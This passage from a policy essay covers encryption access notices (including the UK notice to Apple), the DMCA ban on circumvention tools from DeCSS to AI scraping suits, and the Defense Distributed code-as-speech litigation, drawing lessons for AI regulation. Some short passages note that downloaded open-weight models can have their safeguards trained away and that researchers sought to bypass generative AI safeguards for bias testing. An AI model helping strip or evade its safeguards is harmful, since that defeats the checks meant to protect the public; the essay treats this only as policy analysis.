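In April 2024 Burgess and the federal police commissioner, Reece Kershaw, said publicly that encryption was still obstructing their work. The news agency AAP reported that Burgess wanted more help from technology companies, not new laws. The Guardian (2024) quoted Burgess as saying: "It's the way they design things – we need their help." Its columnist concluded that much of the law was practically useless. That may go too far, because companies may agree to voluntary requests knowing that a notice could follow, and this effect would not appear in any statistics. But five months later Burgess was complaining that lawful requests had gone unanswered and was considering compulsion, so the threat of a notice can't have been very persuasive.

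Cryptographers object most to the power that the Australian government has not used. Schneier calls it the real problem in *Australia Threatens to Force Companies to Break Encryption* because it lets the government make companies put backdoors (hidden ways in) into their own systems.

### The British notice to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also provides for technical capability notices. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that a notice obliges a company to remain able to help when officials bring a warrant, which can include removing encryption the company applied. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance. The company can appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, but it must not reveal that it has received a notice.

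In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the UK government had sent Apple a notice requiring worldwide access to iCloud data protected by an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection. Apple normally holds the keys to iCloud backups and photos, so it can give investigators readable copies. With the setting on, only the user's devices hold the keys to most of the data. That month Apple stopped offering the setting in the United Kingdom but has kept it everywhere else.

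Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judges that Apple "effectively complied" by withdrawing the feature. That seems right for new British users. Apple holds the keys to their backups, so investigators can get the backups with a warrant, and Apple did not have to build anything. Anyone who steals those keys from Apple can read the backups too. But people who had already turned the feature on still had it in November 2026. Apple says they will have to turn it off to keep their accounts, but it had set no deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

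Apple also went to the tribunal, and American politicians took its side. President Trump compared the demand to something "you hear about with China". In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September, which outsiders believe covers only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

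On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri say no court had ever confirmed the existence of such a notice against the government's wishes. The notice's contents remain secret, and the judges have not yet heard argument on whether it is lawful. Apple questions whether the Act lets ministers regulate the security a company offers its customers, and whether the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. The parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027.

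A government spokesperson said after the ruling that Apple had helped to catch criminals for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so." The government has not published how many investigations the notice has helped, and it could not easily have done so while refusing to acknowledge that the notice existed.

Officials and cryptographers also disagree about how criminals behave. Martin mentions a 2018 essay in which technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply abandon a service once they knew the authorities had access to it. Clipper's opponents expected that they would. Both could be right about different products, because a criminal has to buy an encrypting telephone and will probably read about it first, whereas millions of people leave their phone's backup on its default setting.

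### Required features in AI models and chips

In both the American and the British case, the government had to deal with only one large manufacturer, which changed its product quickly. The difficulty in America was that customers could see Clipper's drawbacks and easily buy something else. British iCloud users had fewer convenient alternatives, and most people never change a default. A required feature that makes a product worse for honest users is therefore most likely to fail where they have a good substitute. Apple's response also suggests that a large company will give up a feature in one country before it weakens its product everywhere or openly breaks the law. This evidence comes from only one company, although Anthropic also chose withdrawal in June 2026.

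AI safeguards can burden fewer users than key escrow did. If a law required models to refuse requests for help in making a dangerous virus, most customers would lose nothing because few would ever make such a request, whereas every Clipper user had to let the government keep a key. The safeguard also creates no store of keys to steal, and customers of a hosted model cannot remove it. The rule could still fail as Clipper did if the model refused ordinary biology questions so often that researchers switched to another one. A duty to let officials read customers' conversations would be much closer to key escrow and would probably meet the same objections.

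Safeguards are harder to enforce on open-weight models than they were on Clipper phones. The Clipper chip resisted tampering and rejected calls without a valid access field, so anyone evading the system had to get another phone's chip to accept the call. Someone who downloads a model can train the safeguard away, and no second device checks for it. A required safeguard therefore controls what the developer publishes but has little effect on what people run afterwards. The developer could also withdraw the model from the country concerned, but people there could get copies from abroad.

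Location checks, which would let a manufacturer confirm roughly where an AI chip is, suit this kind of rule better. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and buyers cannot replace one with free software, the alternative that made Clipper look expensive. Revealing a chip's location would do little harm to an honest data centre in a permitted country but would expose a smuggler. Foreign customers may still distrust a chip that reports to an American company, as they distrusted Clipper, and that would matter more once another country sold a comparable chip without the check. People with time and money would also have years to attack the chips. Blaze found a flaw in the NSA's design using only the card's ordinary interface, so it would be sensible to let outside researchers attack a location check before any law requires it.

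## The ban on tools that break copy protection

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 made it illegal to break the copy protection that film studios, record labels and software companies put on their products, or to distribute tools for breaking it. The law let those companies design the protection themselves, whereas the government had designed the Clipper chip and hoped companies would sell it. The ban, in section 1201 of the federal copyright law, has survived its constitutional challenges. Companies that sell players and software have mostly obeyed it, but free programs that copy DVDs have been easy to find since 1999.

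### What section 1201 forbids

Congress passed the Act partly to carry out two international treaties and partly because digital copies are perfect and cost almost nothing to send. According to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals ruling from the Second Circuit, lawmakers wanted to stop piracy before anyone had copied the work.

Section 1201 bans circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, for example by decrypting a film without the copyright owner's authority. It also bans making, importing, selling or giving away circumvention tools, meaning software or devices that defeat such measures. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a product counts as a tool if it meets any one of three conditions: its makers designed it mainly for circumvention, it has little other commercial use,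 or its sellers market it for circumvention.

The rules differ for copy controls, which let people watch or hear a work but stop them copying it. Distributing a tool that defeats a copy control is illegal, but using one is not. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains that what the person does next may still infringe copyright. That person can argue fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Fair use generally does not excuse someone who breaks an access control. AI companies are now disputing in court whether YouTube uses an access control or a copy control.

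A copyright owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each tool. Anyone who breaks the law wilfully and for financial gain also risks up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence. Congress also required one particular lock. From 2000, VHS recorders had to include a copy control that spoiled recordings of protected tapes. Manufacturers could not refuse it the way customers had refused the Clipper chip.

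Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, exempts people whom the ban on circumvention would otherwise keep from using works lawfully. The 2021 list included scholars who analyse large collections of e-books by computer and film-makers who need short clips for criticism or comment. These exemptions do not extend to supplying tools, so a documentary maker may lawfully unlock a disc, but her exemption does not allow anyone to sell her a program that does it. The statute itself allows some tools, notably for encryption research and for making programs work together. Most other exempt users must either write their own software or use a program that someone else distributed illegally.

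In 2024 AI researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 that would let them bypass the safeguards of generative AI models to test the models for bias and other harms. The Copyright Office advised against it, mainly because the researchers' real difficulty was that AI companies could suspend their accounts, which an exemption would not have changed. With a hosted model, the provider's control over access can matter more than copyright law.

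### DeCSS and the DVD licence

Film studios wanted copy protection before they released films on DVD. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts a film so that only a player with the right keys can show it. CSS used 40-bit keys, the length that US export rules then favoured, so the encryption was weak.

The studios also relied on a licence contract that electronics companies had to sign to get the keys. Companies paid an administrative fee of one million yen (about $9,200) for each category of product, and promised to keep the keys secret and not to build equipment whose digital output people could use for copying. Hundreds of manufacturers signed. The licence was a chokepoint, a step in supply that few parties control, because a player could not play an ordinary Hollywood disc without the keys.

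In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old in Norway, worked with two people he knew only online to extract the keys from a licensed software player. He then posted DeCSS, a program that removed a DVD's encryption and saved the film as an ordinary computer file. Johansen said he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, which then had no licensed player. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who tried the American case, was sceptical because DeCSS ran on Windows, but the Second Circuit thought the evidence pointed to a Linux project.

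Hundreds of websites offered DeCSS by the end of 1999. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, and some sites complied. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, refused to remove it from the magazine's site. Eight studios sued him in New York in January 2000. Kaplan issued a preliminary order against posting the program, and Corley took it down. But the order did not cover links, so he kept a list of other sites that had DeCSS and urged readers to post more copies. By July the list had nearly 500 entries. Corley called this "electronic civil disobedience". It counts as evasion in the sense used here, even though it did not violate the order.

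In August 2000, after a trial, Kaplan also banned links to sites that offered DeCSS. He limited that ban to people who knew the program was on the other site and linked there to spread it. Corley's lawyers had argued that any order would be futile because DeCSS was already everywhere. Kaplan admitted this troubled him, but he thought accepting the argument would encourage people to break the law in large enough numbers to make enforcement pointless. He expected the ban on links to matter most for foreign sites, which the studios could not easily sue.

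The trial produced little direct evidence of piracy. An expert for the studios decrypted *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes, but then spent 10 to 20 hours matching the sound to a compressed copy of the picture. An industry investigator had downloaded between five and ten pirated films. But Judge Kaplan ruled that the studios needed to show only a threat of harm, and internet connections were getting faster.

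The Second Circuit upheld the order on 28 November 2001. It accepted that computer code can be speech, but held that Congress could restrict what DeCSS makes a computer do, much as it could restrict skeleton keys. Corley obeyed the order and decided in July 2002 not to take the case to the Supreme Court.

Other programmers republished the method in forms that a judge would find awkward to ban. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who testified for Corley, collected them in an online gallery. Seth Schoen turned the method into a poem of several hundred haiku. Phil Carmody found a prime number whose digits encoded the program, and a company called Copyleft sold T-shirts printed with the source code. The protest resembled the printing of PGP in books, which was a lawful way to export that program, but publishing the method as haiku did not make it legal to distribute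 a working copy of DeCSS.

The body that licensed CSS sued Copyleft, along with many people who had posted the program, in a separate California case based on trade secrets. In February 2004 an appeals court threw out the preliminary injunction in that case because so many people had published the information that it was probably no longer secret. Mass copying therefore defeated the trade-secret claim, but it did not defeat the claim under section 1201, which still applies after everybody has the tool.

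In Norway, prosecutors charged Johansen under a law against breaking into other people's data. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003. It found that he was entitled to open DVDs he had bought and that prosecutors had not proved he used DeCSS for illegal copying. The prosecutors appealed, lost again that December, and gave up. Johansen, who wrote DeCSS, went free because Norway then had no equivalent of section 1201, which barred an American publisher from even linking to the program.

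### Companies that obeyed or left the market

Manufacturers kept to the DVD licence because they needed the keys for future products and because a studio could easily identify and sue a company that sold players in shops. They continued to make machines that played films without copying them, even though anyone could read how CSS worked.

A few American companies tried to sell copying software openly. One was 321 Studios of Missouri, whose DVD X Copy made backup discs. In February 2004 a federal judge in California ordered the company to stop selling any version that decrypted CSS. It removed the decryption code, sold the software without it, and closed that August.

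RealNetworks tried a more cautious design in 2008. It already had a CSS licence, and its $30 program RealDVD kept the copied film encrypted and tied it to the buyer's computers. The studios obtained a temporary order against it within days of the launch. In August 2009 Judge Marilyn Patel, who had ruled in *Bernstein* that source code is speech, blocked further sales. She wrote that a person might well have a fair-use right to back up a DVD, but that selling a tool to do it was still illegal. RealNetworks settled in 2010 by paying the studios $4.5 million and refunding about 2,700 customers.

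Open-source projects complied too, at some inconvenience to their users. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, which are among the best-known Linux distributions (packaged versions of the operating system), leave the CSS decoder out of their standard software. VideoLAN, a non-profit group in France, has openly published a decoder for more than twenty years, but Linux users have to know it exists and add it separately.

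Foreign sellers faced less risk. SlySoft, a company in Antigua, sold programs that copied DVDs and Blu-ray discs to customers around the world. In 2014, an Antiguan court fined its owner $30,000 in a case that the licensing body for Blu-ray encryption helped bring. SlySoft closed in February 2016, and within weeks some of its developers were offering the same software under a new name.

### ElcomSoft, AACS, youtube-dl and Yuzu

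The only widely watched criminal trial of a software company under section 1201 went badly for the government. ElcomSoft, a Russian firm, sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, an employee who had helped write it, after he spoke at a conference in Las Vegas. Adobe had asked for the investigation but withdrew its support a week after the arrest, following protests. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in jail, and prosecutors later set aside the charges against him in return for his testimony.

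A California jury acquitted ElcomSoft in December 2002. The foreman said jurors believed the program was illegal but did not think the company had meant to break American law. The program was lawful in Russia, and ElcomSoft had stopped selling it soon after Adobe complained. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation, so a foreign seller who seems to have acted in good faith is hard to convict. But the arrest of ElcomSoft's programmer probably deterred other researchers far more than the acquittal reassured them, since few people would accept three weeks in jail even if a jury might acquit them a year later.

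AACS, the system that replaced CSS for high-definition discs, let its managers cancel leaked keys. In early 2007 someone published a key that could unlock the discs then on sale. The key was a 128-bit number, usually written as 32 letters and digits. AACS's managers sent legal demands to websites that displayed it, and on 1 May the news-sharing site Digg began deleting posts. Digg's users responded by filling the site with the number, and that evening its founder, Kevin Rose, announced that Digg would stop the deletions. A Google search found about 9,400 pages with the key on the afternoon of 1 May and nearly 300,000 the next morning.

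The demand for removal made the key famous, although most people who posted it had no use for it. The managers of AACS did not sue Digg. They cancelled the key for new discs, but people had published the replacement by the end of May. Takedown demands work especially badly for a secret short enough to fit on a T-shirt. The size of a large AI model's weights would make them much harder to republish as a protest.

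GitHub, a code-hosting service owned by Microsoft, complied with a demand to remove the program youtube-dl but later reversed its decision. The program downloads video from YouTube and many other sites, and its users include journalists and archivists as well as music fans. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, made the demand on 23 October 2020. GitHub took down the project and a group of copies, and users immediately posted others, some on GitHub itself.

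The Electronic Frontier Foundation then argued on the developers' behalf that youtube-dl did not break copy protection, because it handled YouTube's pages much as a browser does. GitHub agreed and restored the project on 16 November. It also set up a $1 million legal defence fund for developers and promised that lawyers and engineers would examine future section 1201 complaints before it removed anything. In Germany, however, record labels won a ruling in 2023 that a company had acted unlawfully by hosting the project's website.

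Nintendo's suit over Yuzu shows how quickly a copyright owner can shut down a project run by a company with an income. Yuzu was free software that let people play Nintendo Switch games on a computer. Users had to supply Nintendo's decryption keys themselves, but Nintendo argued that Yuzu was still a circumvention tool because it used those keys to decrypt games. Nintendo also said people had illegally downloaded one major game more than a million times before its release. It sued Yuzu's developers on 26 February 2024, and on 4 March they agreed to pay $2.4 million, stop work and hand over their website.

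The developers settled within a week, so no court ruled on their best argument, that an emulator containing no keys is lawful. They had been collecting monthly payments from supporters through a registered company, which made them easy to find and gave them something to lose. Other programmers continued the work from copies of the code. That spring GitHub removed about 8,500 of these copies at Nintendo's request, but development continued elsewhere. It is hard to say how much the project suffered, because the programmers who continued it had the code but not the help of the people who understood it best.

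### Security research and *Green v. Department of Justice*

Researchers who look for flaws in software often have to get past the same copy protection that pirates do. In September 2000 the music industry invited the public to test a set of proposed copy protection methods, and a team led by Edward Felten of Princeton University defeated most of them. An industry lawyer warned that the team could be sued under the DMCA if it published its results. The researchers withdrew their paper from a conference in April 2001 and presented it that August, after the industry said it would not sue.

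In 2005 Felten's student Alex Halderman found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG CDs left customers' computers open to attack. He delayed telling the public for several weeks while he took legal advice, and the software spread to more computers in that time.

Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, sued the government in 2016. According to the account of his claims in the D.C. Circuit's *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), fear of liability had led him to avoid certain devices, made him reluctant to tell others about flaws, and prevented him from selling a book on how to get past access controls. He had asked for a research exemption in 2015 and considered the one he got too narrow. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and nobody can count the studies that researchers never began. But Felten and Halderman had already delayed specific findings,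 so Green's fear was reasonable.

Green sued with Andrew Huang, an inventor who wanted to sell a device for saving and editing high-definition video streams. They argued that section 1201 violated the First Amendment. In 2018 the Librarian granted the exemption Green wanted, and in 2021 a judge found that an academic book would not count as a circumvention tool. According to EFF, which represented both men, the government also said it would not prosecute Green over the book. The appeals court ruled in December 2022 that he no longer had grounds to sue over it. As in *Bernstein*, official concessions removed a sympathetic plaintiff before the judges had to decide whether the law could constitutionally apply to him.

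Huang lost on the merits. The court accepted that his device would defeat almost every system for protecting streamed video and found that the government could ban it.

The two men then asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down section 1201 for everyone, and on 2 August 2024 it refused. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote for the court that most of what the section forbids has little to do with speech. For example, an owner who breaks a software lock to repair a "smart" alarm clock isn't expressing anything. She also held that fair use does not entitle people to obtain a work in whatever form they prefer, and that the exemption process is not an unlawful prior restraint. Another person could still show that the law is unconstitutional in a particular case, but would have to bring a new lawsuit.

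### Scraping for AI training

Since 2025, copyright owners and websites have increasingly used section 1201 against AI companies and the firms that collect data for them by scraping, which means automatically copying large amounts of material from websites. AI developers usually defend the copying as fair use, but fair use does not generally excuse breaking an access control. If a court treated the copying of a million videos as a million separate acts, the minimum damages would be $200 million and the maximum $2.5 billion.

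Judges have disagreed over what counts as a lock, but they have been fairly clear that a mere request does not. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that asks automated programs to stay away from certain pages. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein ruled in New York on 15 December 2025 that ignoring such a file is not circumvention. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. A website therefore needs a real barrier to be protected by section 1201.

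YouTube's barrier is harder to classify. Anyone can watch most of its videos for free, but a "rolling cipher", a code that keeps changing, makes it harder to download the underlying files. If the cipher is an access control, an AI company that bypassed it may have broken the law even if training was fair use. If it only controls copying, section 1201 does not forbid bypassing it, and the copyright owner has to sue for the copying itself. Defendants argue that it only controls copying because viewers already have access to the videos. A California court took a similar view of copy controls in 2017, according to Chambers' overview *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*.

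Recent rulings have mostly let copyright owners' claims proceed. In January 2026, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi held in *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between two YouTube creators, that the cipher can be an access control even though the videos are free to view (Slashdot, *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA*, 2026). On 15 April, a New York judge refused to dismiss a similar claim by record labels against Udio, an AI music generator. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026) explains that the labels had to plausibly allege that the cipher controlled access and that Udio had bypassed it. The legal blog internetcases adds that the judge wanted more evidence about the technology before classifying it.

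By early November 2026, two more AI companies had failed to get such suits dismissed. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that TikTok's owner must answer claims that it scraped millions of videos. The video company Runway faces similar claims, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA* covers a motion in which Apple argues that the creators suing it are relying on the wrong part of the law.

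These judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, so none of them has decided that an AI company broke the law. An appeal could still change the result. *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025) describes a suit by the operator of Yout, a site that saves YouTube videos, who wants a court to declare the site legal. He lost in 2022 and appealed, with support from EFF and GitHub. When the labels won their ruling against Udio, *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain* (Whitford, 2026) noted that the labels were still waiting for an appeals decision that could settle whether such claims can succeed against scraping at all.

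AI companies also argue that a person who has lost nothing cannot sue. *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims* (Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues, 2026) points out that federal courts require a concrete injury and that unauthorised access alone may not be one. The paper was written for Gibson Dunn, a firm that often defends large companies. The judge in the ByteDance case was not persuaded, at least at that stage, and found that the creators had plausibly alleged harm.

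Another pair of cases concerns SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's search results and sells them. Google sued SerpApi for getting round SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated collection. A California judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 with permission to refile. Section 1201 protects a lock only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority, and Google mostly displays other people's work. The judge found that Google had not plausibly alleged that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*.

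Reddit did better in a suit over the same system. It accuses SerpApi of taking Reddit posts from Google's results and supplying them to customers such as the AI search company Perplexity. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court let Reddit pursue its claim that SerpApi distributes a tool for defeating an access control. The court dismissed the claim about copy controls because SearchGuard does not limit what people do with material once they have it.

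The court avoided deciding whether circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement. One appeals court required a connection in 2004, in a case about garage-door openers, and another rejected the requirement in 2010. The answer matters for Reddit because its users own the copyright in their posts, an objection Mike Masnick raises on Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page. Masnick thinks both SerpApi suits threaten the open web. Smaller search engines and archives also depend on scraping, so a broad ruling against it would affect more than AI companies.

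### What the ban achieved

Section 1201 has survived legal challenges more clearly than the encryption export controls did. Federal appeals courts upheld it in 2001 and 2024, and the government never had to rewrite it to escape a ruling. The exemptions probably helped, because they gave teachers, film-makers and researchers a reason to focus on the next review, held every three years, instead of trying to overturn the law.

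Compliance was high among companies that sold a visible product in the United States and lower among volunteers and sellers abroad, much as Wu's account of compliance costs would predict. The scraping suits may complicate this pattern. If the allegations are true, rich companies with large legal departments also bypassed technical protections when the data was valuable and they could do it privately. Anyone can see a DVD recorder that copies films in a shop, but outsiders may never learn how a company collected its training data. Regulators should not expect the compliance they got from DVD manufacturers if an AI rule depends on what a developer does inside its own data centre.

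Whether the law worked depends on what Congress wanted it to do. People who looked for circumvention tools could still find them, and DeCSS was on hundreds of sites within months. But the law kept copying features out of ordinary DVD players and copying software out of American shops, so most people never had a copying tool unless they went looking for one.

The effect on piracy is much less certain. One person who decrypts a film can share it with millions who have never heard of CSS, so a few people can undo much of the benefit. Yet Americans spent more on DVDs in the years after DeCSS appeared, which suggests that breaking the copy protection did not ruin the business. Copying may still have been too much trouble for most customers, or they may have been happy to pay for a disc that was cheap and easy to play. We cannot distinguish between these explanations from the sales figures, because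 there was no comparable market in which studios sold the same films without copy protection.

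## Printable gun files and the claim that code is speech

In the case over the DVD program DeCSS, American judges accepted that software can be speech but still banned the program's publication. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes computer files for making guns, has been trying to get a better result since 2015. Its files let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol. In February 2026, the company's dispute with New Jersey led to a new test for when the First Amendment applies to code. That test could also affect whether the US government may restrict the release of AI model weights.

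### The State Department's demand and the 2018 settlement

In May 2013 the company posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company in a letter that the files might fall under the arms-export rules that had once covered encryption, since foreigners could download them. It asked the company to take them down while officials decided whether the rules applied. The company did so, but other sites already had copies.

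Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the demand was a prior restraint. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, voted two to one against suspending the rule during the case. The majority thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the company's loss and did not decide whether the files were speech.

The government was winning the case but settled in June 2018, agreeing to let the company publish its gun files and to pay almost $40,000 of the company's legal costs. Several states, including New Jersey, sued to stop the settlement from taking effect, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked it.

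Federal control survived in a narrower form. The Commerce Department has since taken over export licensing for most ordinary guns, and its rules can require a licence before someone posts a file ready to load into a printer to produce a gun's frame or receiver. Such files are an exception to the exclusion for published material, as encryption was in the 1990s. A future government could try to make the same exception for model weights.

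### New Jersey's law and the company's response

New Jersey also acted on its own. In July 2018 its attorney general told the company to stop publishing the files for New Jersey residents by 1 August, citing the state's public-nuisance and negligence laws. He also urged the company's internet providers to drop it, according to its lawyers (Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The company had taken the files off its website by 31 July. Until November it mailed them to customers on memory sticks and cards instead. The Seattle judge had noted that this was legal under export law as long as the files stayed inside the United States.

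That November, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files, by any means, to anyone in the state who is not licensed or registered as a gun manufacturer. The law covers digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or a part of one. People convicted can face five to ten years in prison.

Defense Distributed exists to promote gun rights, but it complied with the law even while suing. When it resumed distributing files online in 2020, it began screening visitors. As Krause described in the 2026 ruling, it refuses the files to people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence and to everyone outside the United States. Like the developers of the Nintendo emulator Yuzu, the company has a name, an address and paying customers, so a prosecutor could easily find it.

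The company can screen customers because it now sends its files to each approved customer over an encrypted connection. A developer who posts model weights for anonymous download would have to add a similar check to obey a law that depends on who receives them. Even then, an approved customer could share the file with someone who would have failed the check. The New Jersey case ended before the two sides had gathered evidence, so it does not show how many residents got gun files from someone other than the company.

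### What earlier courts held about code

The 2026 ruling depends on the difference between being covered and being protected by the First Amendment. An activity is covered if the First Amendment applies to it, so that the government has to justify restricting it. It is protected only if that justification fails. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered this, but it upheld his conviction because the government needed the cards to run the draft.

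That decision gave courts the test now called intermediate scrutiny, which they use when a law burdens speech but is aimed at something other than its message. The law must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression and must not restrict much more speech than that purpose requires. If a law targets speech for its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored law, and the government usually loses. Prior restraints are also very hard to defend because they stop people from speaking before any court has found the speech unlawful.

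Krause found that *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley* each held something different, though lawyers often cite them together for the slogan that code is speech.

In *Bernstein*, two of the three judges held that the First Amendment covered encryption source code as cryptographers used it, to state ideas precisely, test them and let colleagues check them. They gave no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge called source code a "building tool" whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. The court later withdrew the opinion, but other judges still use its reasoning.

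*Junger* went further. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can use it to exchange ideas, and it did not ask how anyone was using the code. On this view, what a program does matters only later, when a court applies intermediate scrutiny to the government's reasons for restricting it.

In *Corley*, the DeCSS case, the Second Circuit held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech, but that what a program communicates to an ordinary user sometimes is. Code that one programmer shares with another is also protected, whether it is source code or object code. The court still upheld the ban on DeCSS because it passed intermediate scrutiny.

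### The Third Circuit's test

The New Jersey case took more than seven years to reach a ruling, partly because courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed about which of them should hear it. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against the company. Judge Krause, writing for all three judges, agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but refused to presume that it does. People who want First Amendment protection must show that the law burdens a use of code that expresses or communicates ideas. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent is not covered.

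Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison between source code and a musical score. She reasoned that playing music is always expressive, while code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argued that kicking someone in the shins effectively communicates the idea of doing so, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. She also compared code to aeronautical charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as technical products, like a compass.

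To decide whether the First Amendment protects a piece of code, courts in the Third Circuit must now consider:

- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- what it is for
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause did not say how much weight each factor should get.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint lacked the facts the court needed to apply this test. The company listed file formats and said that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". It did not explain what any particular file expressed, or even which files New Jersey's law covered. Some, such as text files about federal gun laws, clearly were not covered. The trial judge had invited the company to add details, but it declined, probably because it wanted a ruling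 that the First Amendment covers all code. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether the gun files are speech, whether the law is a prior restraint, or whether New Jersey can justify it.

The court did reject the company's claim that the words "may be used" make the law too vague because a file one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause replied that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, which juries can answer even if some cases are close. This should help lawmakers who want to regulate AI models by what they can do. But it is much easier to find out whether a file prints a gun than whether a model would help someone make a virus.

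### The petition to the Supreme Court

In August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Blackman and Flores argue that the appeals courts now disagree about the order of the analysis. Under *Junger*, a court starts from the position that the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, and considers the code's function only when it examines the law. In the Third Circuit, a plaintiff must address function first. If Blackman and Flores are right, the same complaint would have survived in Ohio, where *Junger* is binding, and the state would have had to defend its law.

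The conflict with *Junger* looks real, since Krause rejected its reasoning by name. Blackman and Flores have less support from the other courts they cite. *Corley* treated code shared between programmers as speech, but also held that instructions to a computer are not speech. In a 2022 ruling in *Green v. Department of Justice*, the D.C. Circuit wrote that all the appeals courts to address the issue agreed that writing code is speech. But the government had conceded the point, so the judges did not have to decide it.

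Two weeks after the ruling, according to Blackman and Flores, a federal judge in Florida adopted its five-factor test and refused temporary relief to CTRLPew, a company whose filings also lacked the necessary facts. Yet Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, because it confirmed that code can qualify. The ruling can plausibly be read as either a setback or a help for these companies. It gives them a clear way to argue for coverage if they can show what their code expresses, but they will lose if they rely on the slogan that code is speech.

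New Jersey at first chose not to answer the petition. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that the Court requested a response on 24 September, which usually means at least one justice wants to look more closely. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. By early December the Court, which turns down the great majority of petitions, had not announced whether it would hear the case. The company has also asked whether the case belonged in Texas, so the justices could hear it without addressing whether code is speech.

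### Whether model weights are speech

Most of the Third Circuit's factors count against treating model weights as speech, because people distribute weights mainly for computers to run, and the typical user never looks at them. Rozenshtein (2024) made this argument two years before the ruling, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He wrote that anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code for a small model, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean by reading them.

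Rozenshtein allowed for exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, and a court would then apply intermediate scrutiny, which the government could still satisfy. A ban might also violate the rights of people who want to use the model, much as the government could not ban a video game just because players can't read its object code. In 2024 he answered that most people used hosted models and didn't need the weights. That answer is weaker now, because Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, reports that open-weight models are surging in popularity, and people who depend on one could argue that a hosted model is a poor substitute.

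Paradis (2024) makes the main opposing argument in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. A language model's weights represent an enormous collection of human writing, and he doesn't think it matters that they are unreadable, since nobody can read the marks on a CD either. People choose what goes into that collection, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can be expressive, even when a company uses algorithms to do it. Paradis concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny, which would include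 many rules based on compute thresholds.

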